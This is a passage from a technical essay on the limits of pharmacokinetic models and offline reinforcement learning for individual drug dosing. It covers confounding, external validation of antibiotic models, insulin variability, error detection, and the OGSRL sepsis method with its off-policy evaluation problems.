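Virtual cohorts also contain few of the patients who matter most for safety. In a cohort of 1,000, only one or two patients will have a clearance more than three standard deviations below typical. At the rate in the worked example, such a patient would reach about 37 mg/L or more, nearly twice the upper limit. Harm to one patient in a thousand has little effect on the average reward used to train an agent, so a developer has to add such patients deliberately. Even then, the model extrapolates their responses from a curve fitted mostly to patients closer to typical.

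### Equations or a neural network

A neural network could learn to predict the response directly from the records, without compartments. It might pick up patterns that no modeller thought to include, but it would need far more data. The methotrexate model has 17 estimated parameters. A small neural network with five inputs and two hidden layers of 32 units has 1,281, and it would have to learn from 145 patients what is already built into the compartment equations, such as that the body cannot contain more drug than was given. The equations are also easier to check. A pharmacologist can see at once that a clearance of 90 L/h is implausible for methotrexate, but can't judge a single network weight this way.

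The difference matters most at doses missing from the records, which an exploring agent is likely to try. An ordinary neural network may not predict that the drug level rises with the dose. A compartment model does predict this, but it can still be dangerously wrong. Suppose the body removes a drug at a rate of 200 × C/(40 + C) mg/h, where C is the level in mg/L, so that removal approaches a ceiling of 200 mg/h. At infusion rates of 20 and 40 mg/h, the level settles at 4.4 and 10 mg/L. These levels imply clearances of 4.5 and 4.0 L/h, a difference that is easy to miss in noisy records. A modeller who assumes a constant clearance of 4.25 L/h would predict a level of 28 mg/L at 120 mg/h, but the true level would be 60 mg/L.

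Sometimes the modeller suspects that elimination has a ceiling but can't estimate it. *Nonlinear Mixed-Effects Modeling to Characterize the Pharmacokinetics of a Novel Mithramycin Analogue* reports a study in mice where clearance depended on the dose, but a model with saturable elimination gave unstable estimates. The researchers kept a simple power law instead, and describe it as valid only within the dose range they studied.

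Physiologically based models include more mechanistic detail, giving each organ its own volume and blood flow. Laboratory experiments supply much of the information about enzymes and transporters. A modeller can therefore simulate groups missing from the dosing records, such as children, by changing organ sizes and enzyme activity. The same approach can produce a "virtual twin", a model of one identifiable patient. These models need many inputs that hospitals rarely measure, so modellers use default values for the missing ones. Gonçalves and colleagues find that individual data generally improve the predictions, and that kidney function looks especially useful, but that the benefit of adding enzyme genotypes is inconsistent.

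Maier suggests physics-informed neural networks as a compromise. Training penalises the network both for deviating from the data and for violating the mechanistic equations, so the equations constrain it where data are sparse, while the data can still correct the equations. The thesis bases this suggestion on a student project, so it is more a proposal than a finding.

### Where fitting goes wrong

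Many population models come from clinical trials, which are small and choose their patients carefully. Maier gives an example of how much the estimates can depend on the trial. Researchers first estimated the effect of paclitaxel on neutrophils from two studies of patients with several kinds of cancer. When others re-estimated the same model on a later trial in lung cancer, the drug-effect parameter rose by 72%, from 2.6 to 4.48 L/µmol.

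Maier then tested a dosing program that used the old values on simulated patients generated from the new ones. It did about as well as standard dosing, so individualising the doses had brought no benefit. A harder test used virtual patients whose bone marrow became exhausted over repeated cycles, which the program's model did not allow for. In three of the six cycles, the program caused more life-threatening falls in neutrophils than standard dosing did, because it underestimated the drug's effect and chose doses that were too high.

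Hospital records include a wider range of people, but they can leave out some of the highest-risk ones. Blackman and colleagues excluded everyone who had received glucarpidase, a rescue drug for dangerously high methotrexate levels, because it changes clearance. That was sensible for estimating clearance, but the model was probably fitted to too few of the slowest-clearing patients, so it may underestimate the spread of clearance toward dangerously low values.

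Another problem is that different parameter values can fit the same measurement. Suppose a patient gets a single quick dose of 300 mg and staff measure 4.5 mg/L six hours later. A volume of 30 litres with a clearance of 4 L/h fits this reading, but so does a volume of 60 litres with a clearance of 1.07 L/h. On a continuous infusion of 55 mg/h, the patient's level would settle at about 14 mg/L with the first pair of values and 51 mg/L with the second. A second sample 24 hours after the single dose would distinguish them, since the level would be about 0.4 mg/L with the first pair and 3.3 mg/L with the second.

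More patients don't necessarily make up for poor sampling. Maier tested a method that updated a biased paclitaxel model after each of 100 simulated patients. With neutrophil counts every third day, the estimates moved close to the values used in the simulation. Some bias remained with weekly counts, and counts taken only on days 1 and 15 of each cycle also failed to remove the bias. Neutrophils usually reach their lowest point around day 12, between those two measurements.

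### When sicker patients get larger doses

Clinicians choose doses in response to each patient's condition, so the records mix the effect of the dose with the reason for it. This is called confounding, and it can make a model's estimates wrong even when every measurement is accurate.

Suppose a hospital treats two equally large groups with insulin. The sicker patients are resistant to it, and each unit lowers their glucose by 10 mg/dL. Their doctors know this and give 12 units, for a fall of 120. The other patients are more sensitive, at 20 mg/dL per unit, and get 3 units, for a fall of 60. A program that sees only doses and falls will draw a line through these two results:

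fall = 40 + 6.7 × dose

The slope of 6.7 mg/dL per unit is lower than the true effect in either group. If a sensitive patient arrives with a glucose of 240 mg/dL and the target is 140, the program chooses 9 units, which lower this patient's glucose by 180, to 60 mg/dL. If the doctors had given both groups the same range of doses, the program would have learned the average effect of 15 mg/dL per unit and chosen 6.7 units. The patient would have ended up at 107 mg/dL, lower than intended but safe.

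The remedy is to include the reason for the dose as a covariate, but this works only if someone recorded it. A doctor may give a higher dose because the patient looks unwell, and may never record that impression. The methotrexate records have a related problem. When clearance was slow, staff measured levels more often and could raise the dose of leucovorin, which all the patients were receiving alongside methotrexate. Comparing outcomes across leucovorin doses without adjusting for clearance could therefore make leucovorin appear to cause the harm done by slow clearance.

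Confounding has already produced misleading dosing targets. Earlier analyses of sunitinib, a kidney cancer drug, found better outcomes at higher drug levels and produced two widely cited thresholds, 50 and 60.75 ng/mL. But exposure to sunitinib rises during treatment, so patients who respond well and stay on the drug longer can have higher levels because they did well. *Time‐Dependent Bias and Prognostic Confounding in Exposure–Response Analysis of Targeted Therapies* re-examines the relationship and finds no independent benefit of higher exposure at the standard dose. It concludes that clinicians should not use the thresholds to justify raising doses.

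### Where safety bounds come from

The sunitinib case is one reason to set safety bounds from clinical knowledge instead of learning them from dosing records. Another is that good clinicians keep patients away from danger, so the records contain few examples of the harm the bounds are meant to prevent.

The model and the safety limits therefore come from different sources. The glucose limits of 70 and 54 mg/dL come from clinical guidelines, and the model only predicts whether a dose will take glucose below them. In Maier's work, the limit for life-threatening neutropenia, 0.5 billion cells per litre, comes from standard criteria for grading side effects. The program's designer also decides how much weight each error gets, and one of Maier's methods gives life-threatening neutropenia twice the weight of no neutropenia.

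The other end of the neutrophil target has weaker support. Maier treats no fall in neutrophils as a sign of underdosing, partly because patients whose counts fell have tended to live longer. Like the sunitinib thresholds, this association comes from treatment data and could have similar flaws. It seems reasonable to let it influence the reward, but it would be a poor basis for a hard constraint that forces the dose up.

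### How large the errors are in new patients

The basic test of a population model is external validation, in which researchers apply the model unchanged to patients who played no part in building it. Valadez, Harlan and colleagues (2026), in *Predictive accuracy of population meropenem models in critically ill pneumonia patients*, did this for seven published models of meropenem, an antibiotic. Their 17 intensive-care patients supplied 74 drug levels, 31 of them from six patients on continuous dialysis. For each level, the error was

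100% × (predicted − observed) / observed

A model passed if its mean error was within ±20% and its median absolute error was at most 30%. The table shows results only for the models that could represent patients both on and off dialysis, before they used any of a patient's own drug levels. O'Jeanson appears twice because the researchers ran it once with each patient's measured urine output and once with a fixed value.

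| Model | Mean error, all | Median absolute error, all | Mean error, dialysis | Median absolute error, dialysis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rohani | −16.5% | 24.6% | −28.6% | 37.1% |
| Shekar | −15.7% | 26.4% | −25.7% | 34.0% |
| Reed | −0.3% | 32.5% | −26.6% | 33.7% |
| O'Jeanson, measured | −27.2% | 32.2% | −35.2% | 41.1% |
| O'Jeanson, fixed | −19.0% | 33.2% | −39.7% | 45.1% |

Only the Rohani and Shekar models passed overall, and no model passed for patients on dialysis. An average over all patients can mislead. For example, the Reed model's overall mean error is almost zero, but it predicted levels about 27% too low for patients on dialysis, so its predictions for the other patients must have been about 19% too high on average.

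After the models used each patient's own levels, the overall median absolute errors fell to between 6.7% and 14.0%. These figures overstate how well the models predict new levels, because the models were tested on levels they had already used. *Population pharmacokinetics of piperacillin based on multicenter data* reports a fairer test with another antibiotic, in which the first level was used to help predict the second. The median absolute error was below 33.4% without the first level and below 19.1% with it.

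Seventeen patients is a small sample, but other studies found larger errors. In *Population pharmacokinetics of dalbavancin*, one published model of the antibiotic had a median error of −54.6%, while another had −5.0% in the same patients. *Pharmacokinetic model selection for infliximab based on inflammatory bowel disease phenotype* tested twenty models of an antibody drug, and one had errors above 1,000%. Much smaller errors can still change treatment. *Predictive performance of an antibiotic precision dosing software program* compared predictions with measured drug levels in critically ill adults and estimated that about one prediction in three would have led to an unnecessary dosing action.

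## Why a new patient's response departs from the model

A population model can be wrong about a new patient for several reasons, and more measurements from that patient help with only some of them. The prediction error has three parts:

measured − predicted = [f(θᵢ) − f(θ̂)] + [true response − f(θᵢ)] + measurement error

Here f is the model's prediction, θ̂ is the set of parameter values in use, and θᵢ is the set that would fit patient i best. A better parameter estimate moves θ̂ towards θᵢ and shrinks the first bracket. The second bracket is the model's remaining error at θᵢ, which no parameter estimate can remove.

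### Ordinary variation and unrecorded traits

In the simplest case, the patient is of a kind the model already covers but has values far from typical. Castagna, Lepore and colleagues (2025), in *The high hourly overnight variability of insulin requirements*, studied 55 adults with type 1 diabetes who used automated pumps and had similar overall glucose control. Between midnight and 7 am, these adults needed an average of 0.13 units of insulin per kilogram, with a range of 0.04 to 0.28. A first guess at the average would be more than three times what someone at the bottom of that range needed. The patient's own data can correct this error if the first doses are cautious enough.

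An unrecorded trait can have an equally large effect. Transplant patients take tacrolimus to prevent organ rejection, but too much can injure the kidneys. Some people, called expressers, have a gene variant that gives them a working CYP3A5 enzyme, which breaks the drug down. *Cohort Study to Determine the Impact of CYP3A5 Genotype on Tacrolimus Dosing* looked at 33 heart recipients whose dosing did not account for the gene. Both groups started on similar doses, but expressers needed a median of 10 mg a day to reach the target level and took 14 days to get there, while the others needed 5 mg and took 7.5 days.

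A controller can correct for this without knowing the genotype, because the measured levels show that clearance is high whatever the reason. Knowing the genotype would allow the correction before the first dose, but *A Novel Laboratory-Developed Test Using Multiplex qPCR to Further Personalize Tacrolimus Dosing* attributes only about half of the individual variation in tacrolimus metabolism to this gene. In the studies it cites, expressers' clearance of the oral drug ranged from 1.45 to 2.4 times that of other patients.

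Sometimes the missing trait is an ordinary laboratory value. Gonçalves and colleagues describe a model that tended to overestimate levels of the antibiotic vancomycin in patients with sepsis. After the modellers added each patient's creatinine clearance, a measure of kidney function, 88% of the measured levels were within 30% of the prediction.

### Patients the data did not cover

Warfarin, which prevents blood clots, shows what can happen when a dosing formula is used for patients unlike those whose data it was based on. Doctors monitor the drug's effect with the international normalized ratio (INR), which rises as blood takes longer to clot. The usual target range is 2 to 3, because a lower INR raises the risk of clots and a higher one raises the risk of bleeding.

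Kimmel, French and colleagues (2013), in *A Pharmacogenetic versus a Clinical Algorithm for Warfarin Dosing*, randomised 1,015 patients to dosing formulas for the first five days that used either clinical characteristics alone or clinical characteristics plus variants of two genes. Black patients dosed with the genetic formulas spent 35.2% of the first four weeks in the target INR range, compared with 43.5% for those dosed with the clinical formulas, and had more INRs above the range.

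A likely reason is that the standard formulas omit several variants that matter in people of African ancestry, as *Cardiovascular precision medicine* reports. The formulas did have a term for race, but a single term shifts the dose by the same amount for everyone in the group, whether or not they carry a missing variant. Kimmel and colleagues allow that the difference between groups could be due to chance, although they had planned the comparison in advance and expected a difference.

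A better estimate helps here too, because INR measurements can show that a particular patient needs less warfarin. But the model's stated uncertainty may also be too low for the new population, and then a controller will not be cautious enough at the start. In *young children have higher variability of insulin requirements*, the night-to-night variation in young children's insulin was about 11 percentage points higher than in adults. A model fitted to adults would understate how much a child's needs vary, even if it had the child's average right. *The role of automated insulin delivery technology in diabetes* reports that day-to-day variation was highest in adults with type 2 diabetes. *Safety Generalization Under Distribution Shift in Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) studies the same problem for RL policies applied to unfamiliar simulated patients.

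### The same patient on another night

A correct estimate of a patient's response can be wrong a week later. Ruan, Thabit and colleagues (2016), in *Variability of insulin requirements over 12-weeks of closed-loop insulin delivery*, analysed 1,918 nights from 32 adults whose pumps adjusted insulin automatically. The within-person coefficient of variation (the standard deviation divided by the mean) was 31% for overnight insulin, 22% for daytime insulin and 17% for the daily total. On individual nights, people received from about half to three times the insulin their earlier pump settings would have delivered. Besides food, exercise and illness, possible causes include stress, the menstrual cycle and uneven absorption under the skin.

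Specialist pump trainers had spent four to six weeks tuning those earlier settings using glucose monitoring. Average overnight insulin under automatic control was still 31% higher than the tuned amount. Ruan and colleagues suspect that fear of low glucose at night had kept the settings low. If so, some of the gap was deliberate caution.

Castagna and colleagues found coefficients of variation above 63% in hourly insulin delivery for every participant. I would not attribute all of that variation to changing physiology, because both studies measured the insulin that the pumps delivered, and a pump that gives too much in one hour and cuts back in the next adds variation of its own. Consistent with this, the only characteristic associated with more variable insulin was more variable glucose.

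How much re-estimation helps depends on how fast the patient changes. According to *Trends in total daily dose and variability of insulin requirements*, the insulin needs of children and adolescents more than double in the four years after diagnosis. A doubling over 48 months is about 1.5% a month, which a controller can easily follow. Changes from night to night are much harder to follow. If needs on different nights were independent with a spread of 31%, a controller that set tonight's insulin to last night's need would have a typical error of 44%, compared with 31% if it used the long-run average. Needs on different nights are probably not fully independent, since an illness lasts for days, so some tracking should help.

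### Errors that no parameter value removes

If the equations have the wrong form, refitting them gives parameter values that work only near the doses already tried. For example, Bergman's laboratory had to reject insulin models without a delay, based on measurements.

The drug from the previous section, whose elimination has a ceiling, shows how this affects dosing. After an infusion at 40 mg/h, a controller that assumes constant clearance estimates it at 4 L/h. To reach 30 mg/L, it sets the rate to 120 mg/h, and the level climbs to 60 mg/L. The controller then estimates a clearance of 2 L/h and cuts the rate to 60 mg/h, which lowers the level to about 17 mg/L. Each estimate was accurate for the rate that produced it, but together they make the patient's clearance appear to keep changing.

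Tian and colleagues make a related criticism of methods that use RL to tune the parameters of a controller's model. These methods assume the mismatch comes from the parameters, but it can also come from processes the model leaves out or from computing a continuous process in separate steps.

Events outside the model can do more damage, because the program adjusts its parameter estimates to fit them. If a patient at home takes only every second tablet, the average drug level is half what the model predicts, so the program doubles its estimate of clearance and therefore the dose. If the patient then goes into hospital, where nurses give every tablet, the level rises to twice the target. The original estimate was correct, and the program needed a record of the missed tablets.

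An unannounced meal has a similar effect on glucose. In Tian and colleagues' simulation, the meal adds about 38 mg/dL of glucose in the first ten minutes. If nobody has told the controller about the meal, this looks like sudden resistance to insulin. Automated pumps already have to compensate for missing information about meals. In the study of children after diagnosis, the pump's algorithm delivered a growing share of the insulin over the years, and a likely reason is that the children increasingly missed or underestimated their mealtime doses.

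### A stronger, slower response

Tian and colleagues' simulated glucose patient differs from their estimated model only in parameter values, so a better estimate could in principle remove the whole mismatch. The case is still difficult because the mismatch looks harmless at first.

Under a constant insulin infusion a, plasma insulin settles when the body removes it as fast as it arrives, so I − Ib = a/n. Insulin action settles when p2X = p3(I − Ib). Together these give

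X = a × p3 / (p2 n)

so p3/(p2 n) is the steady insulin effect per unit of infusion.

| Quantity | Estimated model | Simulated patient | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| n (per minute) | 0.2814 | 0.2 | −29% |
| p2 (per minute) | 0.0142 | 0.005 | −65% |
| p3 | 0.000015 | 0.000005 | −67% |
| Steady effect, p3/(p2 n) | 0.00375 | 0.005 | +33% |
| Time constant, 1/p2 (minutes) | 70 | 200 | +184% |

Insulin's overall effect is 33% stronger in this patient than in the model, and so is the total effect of a single dose. The patient's lower n keeps insulin in the plasma longer, which strengthens its effect. Insulin sensitivity, p3/p2, is just 5% lower than in the model. Plasma insulin builds up its action at only a third of the expected rate (p3), which alone would weaken the response, but the action also fades at about a third of the expected rate (p2).

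The time constant is the time insulin action takes to fade to about 37% of its value after insulin has left the plasma. It is 200 minutes in this patient, compared with 70 minutes in the model.

Suppose glucose is 250 mg/dL with no meal on the way, and a controller uses the estimated model to choose a single quick dose that should bring it to 110. Solving the equations for the model and the patient gives these values in mg/dL:

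| Time after the dose | Model's forecast | Simulated patient |
|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 159 | 192 |
| 2 hours | 129 | 155 |
| 3 hours | 118 | 132 |
| 4.5 hours | 112 | 112 |
| 8 hours | 110 | 93 |
| Eventually | 110 | 84 |

The dose is too large, but for four and a half hours glucose stays above the forecast, as it would if the dose were too small. Acting on these early readings is dangerous because the controller has to rely on the model to estimate how much the insulin will still lower glucose. After an hour, the model predicts that the first dose will lower glucose from 192 to only 133, so the controller adds a second dose, 23% as large as the first, to cover the rest of the needed drop. Glucose then ends near 65.

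Unlike in the simple insulin stacking described earlier, the controller did subtract the insulin still at work, but it subtracted too little because the model assumes that the effect fades much sooner than it does. Tian and colleagues' own controller, which replans every ten minutes, avoided failures at this mismatch but not at some larger ones.

### What an average error leaves out

Patients in the warfarin trial spent 45.2% of the time in range with the genetic formulas and 45.4% with the clinical ones, but this overall result hid a difference between groups. The genetic formulas did 2.8 percentage points better among the 700 patients who were not Black and 8.3 points worse among the 255 who were. Weighted by the numbers of patients, the gain and the loss nearly cancel. *Ethnic Diversity and Warfarin Pharmacogenomics* notes that a later trial, in which only 6% of the patients were Black,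 found a benefit of 3.4 points from genetic dosing. The average depends on who enrolls, so a new patient needs to know the result for people like them.

A model that is accurate on average can also be inaccurate for patients who need unusual doses. *Estimation of the warfarin dose with clinical and pharmacogenetic data* developed formulas using data from 4,043 patients and evaluated them partly by the share of predictions within 20% of the dose each patient eventually needed. Under that measure, a prediction 25% too high counts the same as one that is triple the needed dose. *Warfarin*, a review of the drug, reports that such formulas are less accurate for people who need very low or very high doses.

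A formula that explains only part of the variation in dose should be expected to err for patients with unusual needs, because its predictions cluster around the mean. The genetic formula for the starting dose in Kimmel and colleagues' trial explained 48% of the variation. Suppose the doses patients need follow a bell curve with a mean of 5 mg a day and a standard deviation of 1.75 mg. For patients who need just 1.5 mg, a well-fitted linear formula that explains 48% of the variation would predict about 3.3 mg on average, more than twice the right dose. It would underdose patients at the other extreme, and its average error across all patients would be zero.

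The direction of an error matters because the two sides of the target are not equally dangerous. In the glucose example, if a dose's effect is 60% too weak, the patient stays at 180 mg/dL, still just in range. If the effect is 60% too strong, glucose falls to 67 mg/dL. The Magni risk function penalizes the second error about eight times as heavily as the first.

Underpredicting drug levels also causes a larger dosing error than overpredicting them by the same percentage. If a model predicts levels 27% too low, as one meropenem model did for dialysis patients, a dose chosen to reach the target will produce a level 37% above it. If the model predicts levels 27% too high, the resulting level will be 21% below target. A validation study for a dosing controller should therefore report overdosing and underdosing separately, along with the largest errors in each direction.

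### Detecting deviation from prediction errors

A controller can compare each measurement with the model's forecast. To judge whether a difference is surprising, it divides the error by the spread it expected:

z = (ln measured − ln predicted) / s

For a drug level, s combines uncertainty about the patient with measurement error. If the model fits, z should average about zero, have a standard deviation of about one, and show no pattern over time.

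A new patient's reading can be dangerous without being surprising. In the previous section's infusion example, the patient whose clearance was one standard deviation below typical ended up above the window, at 20.2 mg/L instead of the predicted 15. With between-patient variation of 30% and an assay error of 10%, s is 0.32, so z is only 0.95, well within the expected range. If the same patient had started with a typical clearance that later fell by the same proportion, one earlier measurement would have reduced s to about 0.14, and z would be 2.2. Detection therefore works better for a change in a familiar patient than for a new patient whose clearance was always unusual. A controller also has to check every measured level against the safety bound, even when the reading is unsurprising.

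Small errors in the same direction can add up to strong evidence. A standard way to accumulate them is the cumulative sum,

S_new = max(0, S_old + z − k)

with an alarm when S passes a threshold. The allowance k stops ordinary noise from building up, and a second sum with the sign of z reversed catches errors in the other direction. With k at 0.5 and a threshold of 4, errors that average one standard deviation raise the alarm after about eight readings. That takes 40 minutes with a glucose sensor that reads every five minutes, but eight days with a daily blood test. Successive glucose errors tend to resemble each other, because a single meal affects many readings, so a glucose controller needs a higher threshold to avoid false alarms.

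An alarm does not identify the cause, and correcting for the wrong one can be worse than not correcting at all. In the worked example, the reading after one hour was 192 instead of 159. A controller that attributes the whole difference to insulin sensitivity will estimate that the patient is 42% less sensitive than the model, when the total effect of insulin is actually 33% stronger. It then gives a second dose 72% as large as the first. Glucose falls below 54 about six hours after the first dose and ends near 38. The controller cannot use the early readings to tell a weak response from a slow one, because the two look alike until the insulin's effect should have started to fade.

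Delay can also hide an overdose until the controller can no longer prevent it. Suppose the simulated patient's p3 were 0.0000075, still half the model's value. The total effect of the first dose would then be twice what the model predicts, enough to lower glucose to about 48 without a second dose. Yet after an hour the reading would be 169, above the forecast of 159, and it would not drop below the forecast for more than an hour and a half after the dose. By then the controller could only withhold further insulin and warn the patient, who would have until about the fifth hour to eat before glucose fell below 70.

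A dose that is too high is harder to correct in chemotherapy. Maier criticises existing dosing methods for failing to account for delayed effects. With paclitaxel, for example, neutrophils reach their lowest point around day 12, long after the infusion has ended. If a patient is unusually sensitive, their count may already be dangerously low by the time this becomes clear, and the controller can then adjust only the next cycle's dose.

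## Learning a dosing policy from records alone

A developer can also train a policy directly on the records used to estimate a patient model. In offline RL, a program learns its policy entirely from stored treatment histories, so no patient receives a dose just to give the program data. The developer divides each history into steps, each with the patient's state, the dose, the reward and the next state. Doctors or a device use the policy only after training has finished.

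### Why rare doses look too good

Many offline methods build on Q-learning, which estimates Q(s, a), the total reward to expect after giving dose a in state s. For each recorded step, the program moves Q(s, a) towards

r + γ × max Q(s′, a′)

where s′ is the next state and the maximum is over all the doses a′ that could follow. *DeepEN* (2025), which applies RL to feeding intensive-care patients, explains that this maximum favours overestimates, especially where the data are sparse.

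Suppose two common doses are each worth 0 and a rare third dose is worth −1. The records give estimates with a standard error of 0.1 for each common dose and 2 for the rare one. The program will then rank the rare dose first about 30% of the time, and when it does, the dose's estimated value will average about +1.3.

A program that could experiment would give the rare dose, record the poor result and lower its estimate, but an offline program never gets that result. *From Robotics to Sepsis Treatment* (2026) describes how the error then spreads, because each inflated value feeds into the estimates for earlier states and makes doses that lead towards the rare one look good too.

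The usual remedies keep the policy close to the combinations of state and dose that the records cover well, known as the support of the data. *Exploring a Graph-based Approach to Offline Reinforcement Learning for Sepsis Treatment* (2025) uses batch-constrained Q-learning, which prevents the program from assigning value to doses absent from the data. Conservative Q-learning (CQL) still allows such doses but lowers their estimated values and raises those of recorded doses.

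These methods penalise a dose for being rare, whether doctors avoided it because it was dangerous or never thought of it. They also don't prevent a series of common doses from putting the patient in a state that is rare in the records. A litre of intravenous fluid in four hours may be a common dose, but giving it 12 times in a row adds up to 12 litres in two days. Few recorded patients will have received that much, so the program has little basis for choosing the next dose.

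### Keeping the patient within the records

Yan, Shen and colleagues (2025) address this drift in *Offline Guarded Safe Reinforcement Learning for Medical Treatment Optimization Strategies* by restricting states as well as doses. They tested their method, OGSRL, on sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The policy chooses the amount of intravenous fluid and the dose of vasopressors, drugs that raise blood pressure.

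OGSRL first marks the region that the data support. It treats each recorded state and dose as one point and fits a polynomial boundary as tightly as possible around all but a chosen share of the points. Fitting this boundary is too slow for large datasets, so the experiments used a kernel density estimate instead. The estimate places a small bump at every recorded point and adds the bumps, so the sum is high where records are plentiful. The program sets a cut-off so that a chosen share of the recorded points, say 5%, falls below it, and treats anything below the cut-off as unsupported.

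The program also fits a model of how patients change from one step to the next, and searches for the best policy within that model:

maximise E[ Σ γʰ rₕ ] subject to E[ Σ γʰ gₕ ] ≤ β and E[ Σ γʰ cₕ ] ≤ c̄

Here h counts the steps, and g is 1 when the state and dose are outside the supported region and 0 otherwise, so β limits how often the policy can leave that region. The cost c represents physiological danger, and c̄ is its limit. Yan and colleagues require blood oxygen saturation of at least 92% and urine output of at least 0.5 mL per kilogram per hour, or 35 mL an hour for a 70 kg patient. These thresholds come from clinical knowledge and are needed because a treatment can be common in the records and still be unsafe.

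Both budgets are averages over patients, so, like the cost budgets discussed earlier, they can hide harm concentrated in a minority.

### What the guarantee requires

Yan and colleagues prove that a policy within the first budget keeps the patient in the supported region for a set number of steps with probability at least 1 − δ − β, where δ allows for the chance that the fitted region is wrong. The proof uses the link described earlier between a cost budget and the probability of any violation. They also show that if the designer tightens the safety limits enough to cover the model's error, the policy meets the original limits with probability at least 1 − 2β − 4δ, which is 94% when β and δ are both 0.01.

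The proofs assume that the density of the data varies smoothly and stays above some minimum everywhere in the supported region. Yan and colleagues call the minimum a strong assumption in general, but reasonable if the policy avoids sparsely covered areas. Their argument for extending the results from the fitted model to actual patients is weaker. They expect the model's error to be small inside the region and over short periods, but acknowledge that this reasoning is heuristic. This is a serious gap for dosing an individual, because the method would need to control that mismatch between the model and the patient.

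The amount of data required is also a problem. Part of the error bound is proportional to

1 / √(N × b²ⁿ⁺ᵐ)

where N is the number of recorded steps, b is the width of the bumps, n is the number of state features and m is the number of doses chosen at each step. The sepsis study has 13 features and two doses, so the exponent is 28. Narrower bumps reduce the other part of the error, but halving their width without increasing this part takes 2²⁸, or about 268 million, times as much data. The study has at most about 380,000 steps.

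In the May 2025 preprint, the condition for learning the supported region is surprisingly easy to meet. In a space of 15 dimensions, 16 recorded points would be enough with δ at 0.01 and a margin of one percentage point between the share of points the fitted region may exclude and the target share. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard bound for averages, would require about 23,000 independent points even for a region fixed in advance. The guarantee is therefore more useful for describing what would happen with very large amounts of data than as a safety figure for this policy.

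### The sepsis results

The data came from 18,923 intensive-care stays in MIMIC-III, a public database of hospital records, with each stay divided into four-hour steps. The reward was the reciprocal of the SOFA score, which rates organ failure from 0 to 24, so it increases very little when the sickest patients improve. An improvement from 2 to 1 adds 0.5 to the reward, while one from 12 to 11 adds less than 0.008. The 13 features also leave out blood pressure, although vasopressors are given to raise it.

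Yan and colleagues compared learners with and without the guardian, their name for the check on whether a point is supported. The last row with the guardian shows the full OGSRL method. Agreement is the share of steps at which the policy's doses were close to the doctors'.

| Learner | Agreement without guardian | Agreement with guardian | Estimated mortality without guardian | Estimated mortality with guardian |
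|---|---|---|---|---|
| CQL | 78.9% | 90.9% | 4.86% | 5.53% |
| CCQL, a variant of CQL | 82.7% | 82.7% | 4.81% | 5.17% |
| Model-based, no safety cost | 0.004% | 57.1% | not given | 2.32% |
| Model-based, with safety cost | 0.004% | 54.9% | not given | 1.38% |

Estimated mortality was 1.38% under the full method, 78% lower than the 6.32% under the doctors' care. The method's reward was 51% higher than the doctors'.

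The clearest evidence for the guardian is the change in the model-based learners' agreement with doctors. Without the guardian, their doses almost never resembled a doctor's, probably because they had learned to exploit errors in the model. The mortality figures are much weaker evidence. They come from a program that simulates patients by predicting each next state from similar cases in the records. As in Maier's paclitaxel study, the model-based learners trained in the same kind of simulator used to test them. For both CQL learners, estimated mortality was slightly higher with the guardian.

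### Learning the reward from doctors

OGSRL's designers chose its reward and safety limits. In *OMG-RL*, Lim and Lee (2024) instead learned the reward from doctors' use of heparin, a drug that prevents blood clots but can cause bleeding. Their program looks for a reward function that scores the recorded treatments above those its current policy produces in a simulator. It then improves the policy under that reward, with a CQL-style penalty to limit the effect of simulator errors, and repeats both steps. The learned reward could capture considerations that doctors act on but never write down.

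To check the result, Lim and Lee scored the policy on aPTT, a measure of clotting time, with a target of 60 to 100 seconds. The score rose during training, which suggests that the learned reward had captured part of what doctors aim for. But the score is about −1 at both 105 and 200 seconds, so a slight overdose scores about the same as a dangerous one.

More records did not always help. The score was 11.7 with 100 patients, 19.5 with 500 and 12.7 with 1,500. Lim and Lee suggest that the quality of the records varied. Their method, OMG-RL, assumes that every recorded treatment was expert. If doctors habitually underdosed some patients, the program could learn to treat underdosing as the goal, and it has no separate safety bound to limit the harm.

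### Estimating results before anyone uses the policy

Off-policy evaluation uses data produced by one policy, in this case the doctors' choices, to estimate how well a new policy would do. *ALPACA* (2026), which presents a simulated environment for treating Alzheimer's disease, calls it the second major bottleneck in offline RL, after the overvaluing of rare actions. Simulation is one way to make the estimate, but the simulator's errors carry over into it.

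Importance sampling needs no model of the patient. It uses the recorded outcomes but gives each patient a weight, found by multiplying this ratio over all the decisions in their treatment:

probability that the new policy gives the recorded dose / probability that the doctors give it

Suppose 1,000 patients each had three dosing decisions. At each decision, doctors gave a high dose 10% of the time and a low dose otherwise, while the new policy would give the high dose 90% of the time. Each high dose multiplies the importance weight of a patient's record by 9, and each low dose divides it by 9.

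| High doses received | Expected patients | Weight of each | Share of total weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1 | 729 | 72.9% |
| 2 | 27 | 9 | 24.3% |
| 1 | 243 | 0.11 | 2.7% |
| 0 | 729 | 0.0014 | 0.1% |

One patient accounts for nearly three quarters of the weight. Assuming 80% survival in each of the other groups, the estimated survival under the new policy is 95% if this patient lived and 22% if they died. The effective sample size, (Σw)² / Σw², is 1.9, so the estimate is about as reliable as one from two patients who had followed the new policy.

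Smaller changes in policy cause the same problem when there are many decisions. If the new policy gives the high dose 20% of the time instead of 10%, the effective sample is still about 12% of the records after 20 decisions. After 144 decisions, which is one day of insulin dosing at ten-minute intervals, it is about one record in four million.

Several variants of importance sampling produce estimates with lower variance. Doubly robust methods, for example, combine the importance weights with a model's predictions, but *Challenges for Reinforcement Learning in Healthcare* (2021) notes that they still depend on the effective sample size. *Evaluating Reinforcement Learning Algorithms in Observational Health Settings* (2018) tested four importance-sampling methods on sepsis treatment and judged all of them unreliable.

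The problem persists in larger datasets. *Confounding Masquerading as Improvement* (Rhee, 2026), a preprint from the company JLK, analysed the choice of clot-preventing drugs for 44,894 stroke patients in South Korea. Even with only two decision points per patient, the effective sample size was about 94 patients, or 0.21% of the total.

Rhee relied mainly on fitted Q-evaluation instead. This method learns the value of one fixed policy by replacing the maximum in the Q-learning formula with the value of the action that policy would take, which removes the main source of inflation. Over about 450 training runs, the learners' own Q-values were 5 to 131 times as high as the fitted estimates. Rhee found that three highly cited clinical RL papers did not report this check.

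Even the fitted estimate was misleading at first. It showed a small, statistically significant gain over doctors, but the gain was no longer significant after Rhee corrected the reward for how ill patients were on arrival. The uncorrected estimate had a form of the confounding described earlier.

### The first use is still a test

Offline RL removes exploration during training, but the finished policy is still untested on patients until the first one is treated with it. Estimates of its performance from the records are most reliable when it closely follows what doctors already do, but such a policy can improve little on current care. If a policy differs enough to be much better, the records will contain few patients who were treated that way, which makes the estimate less reliable.

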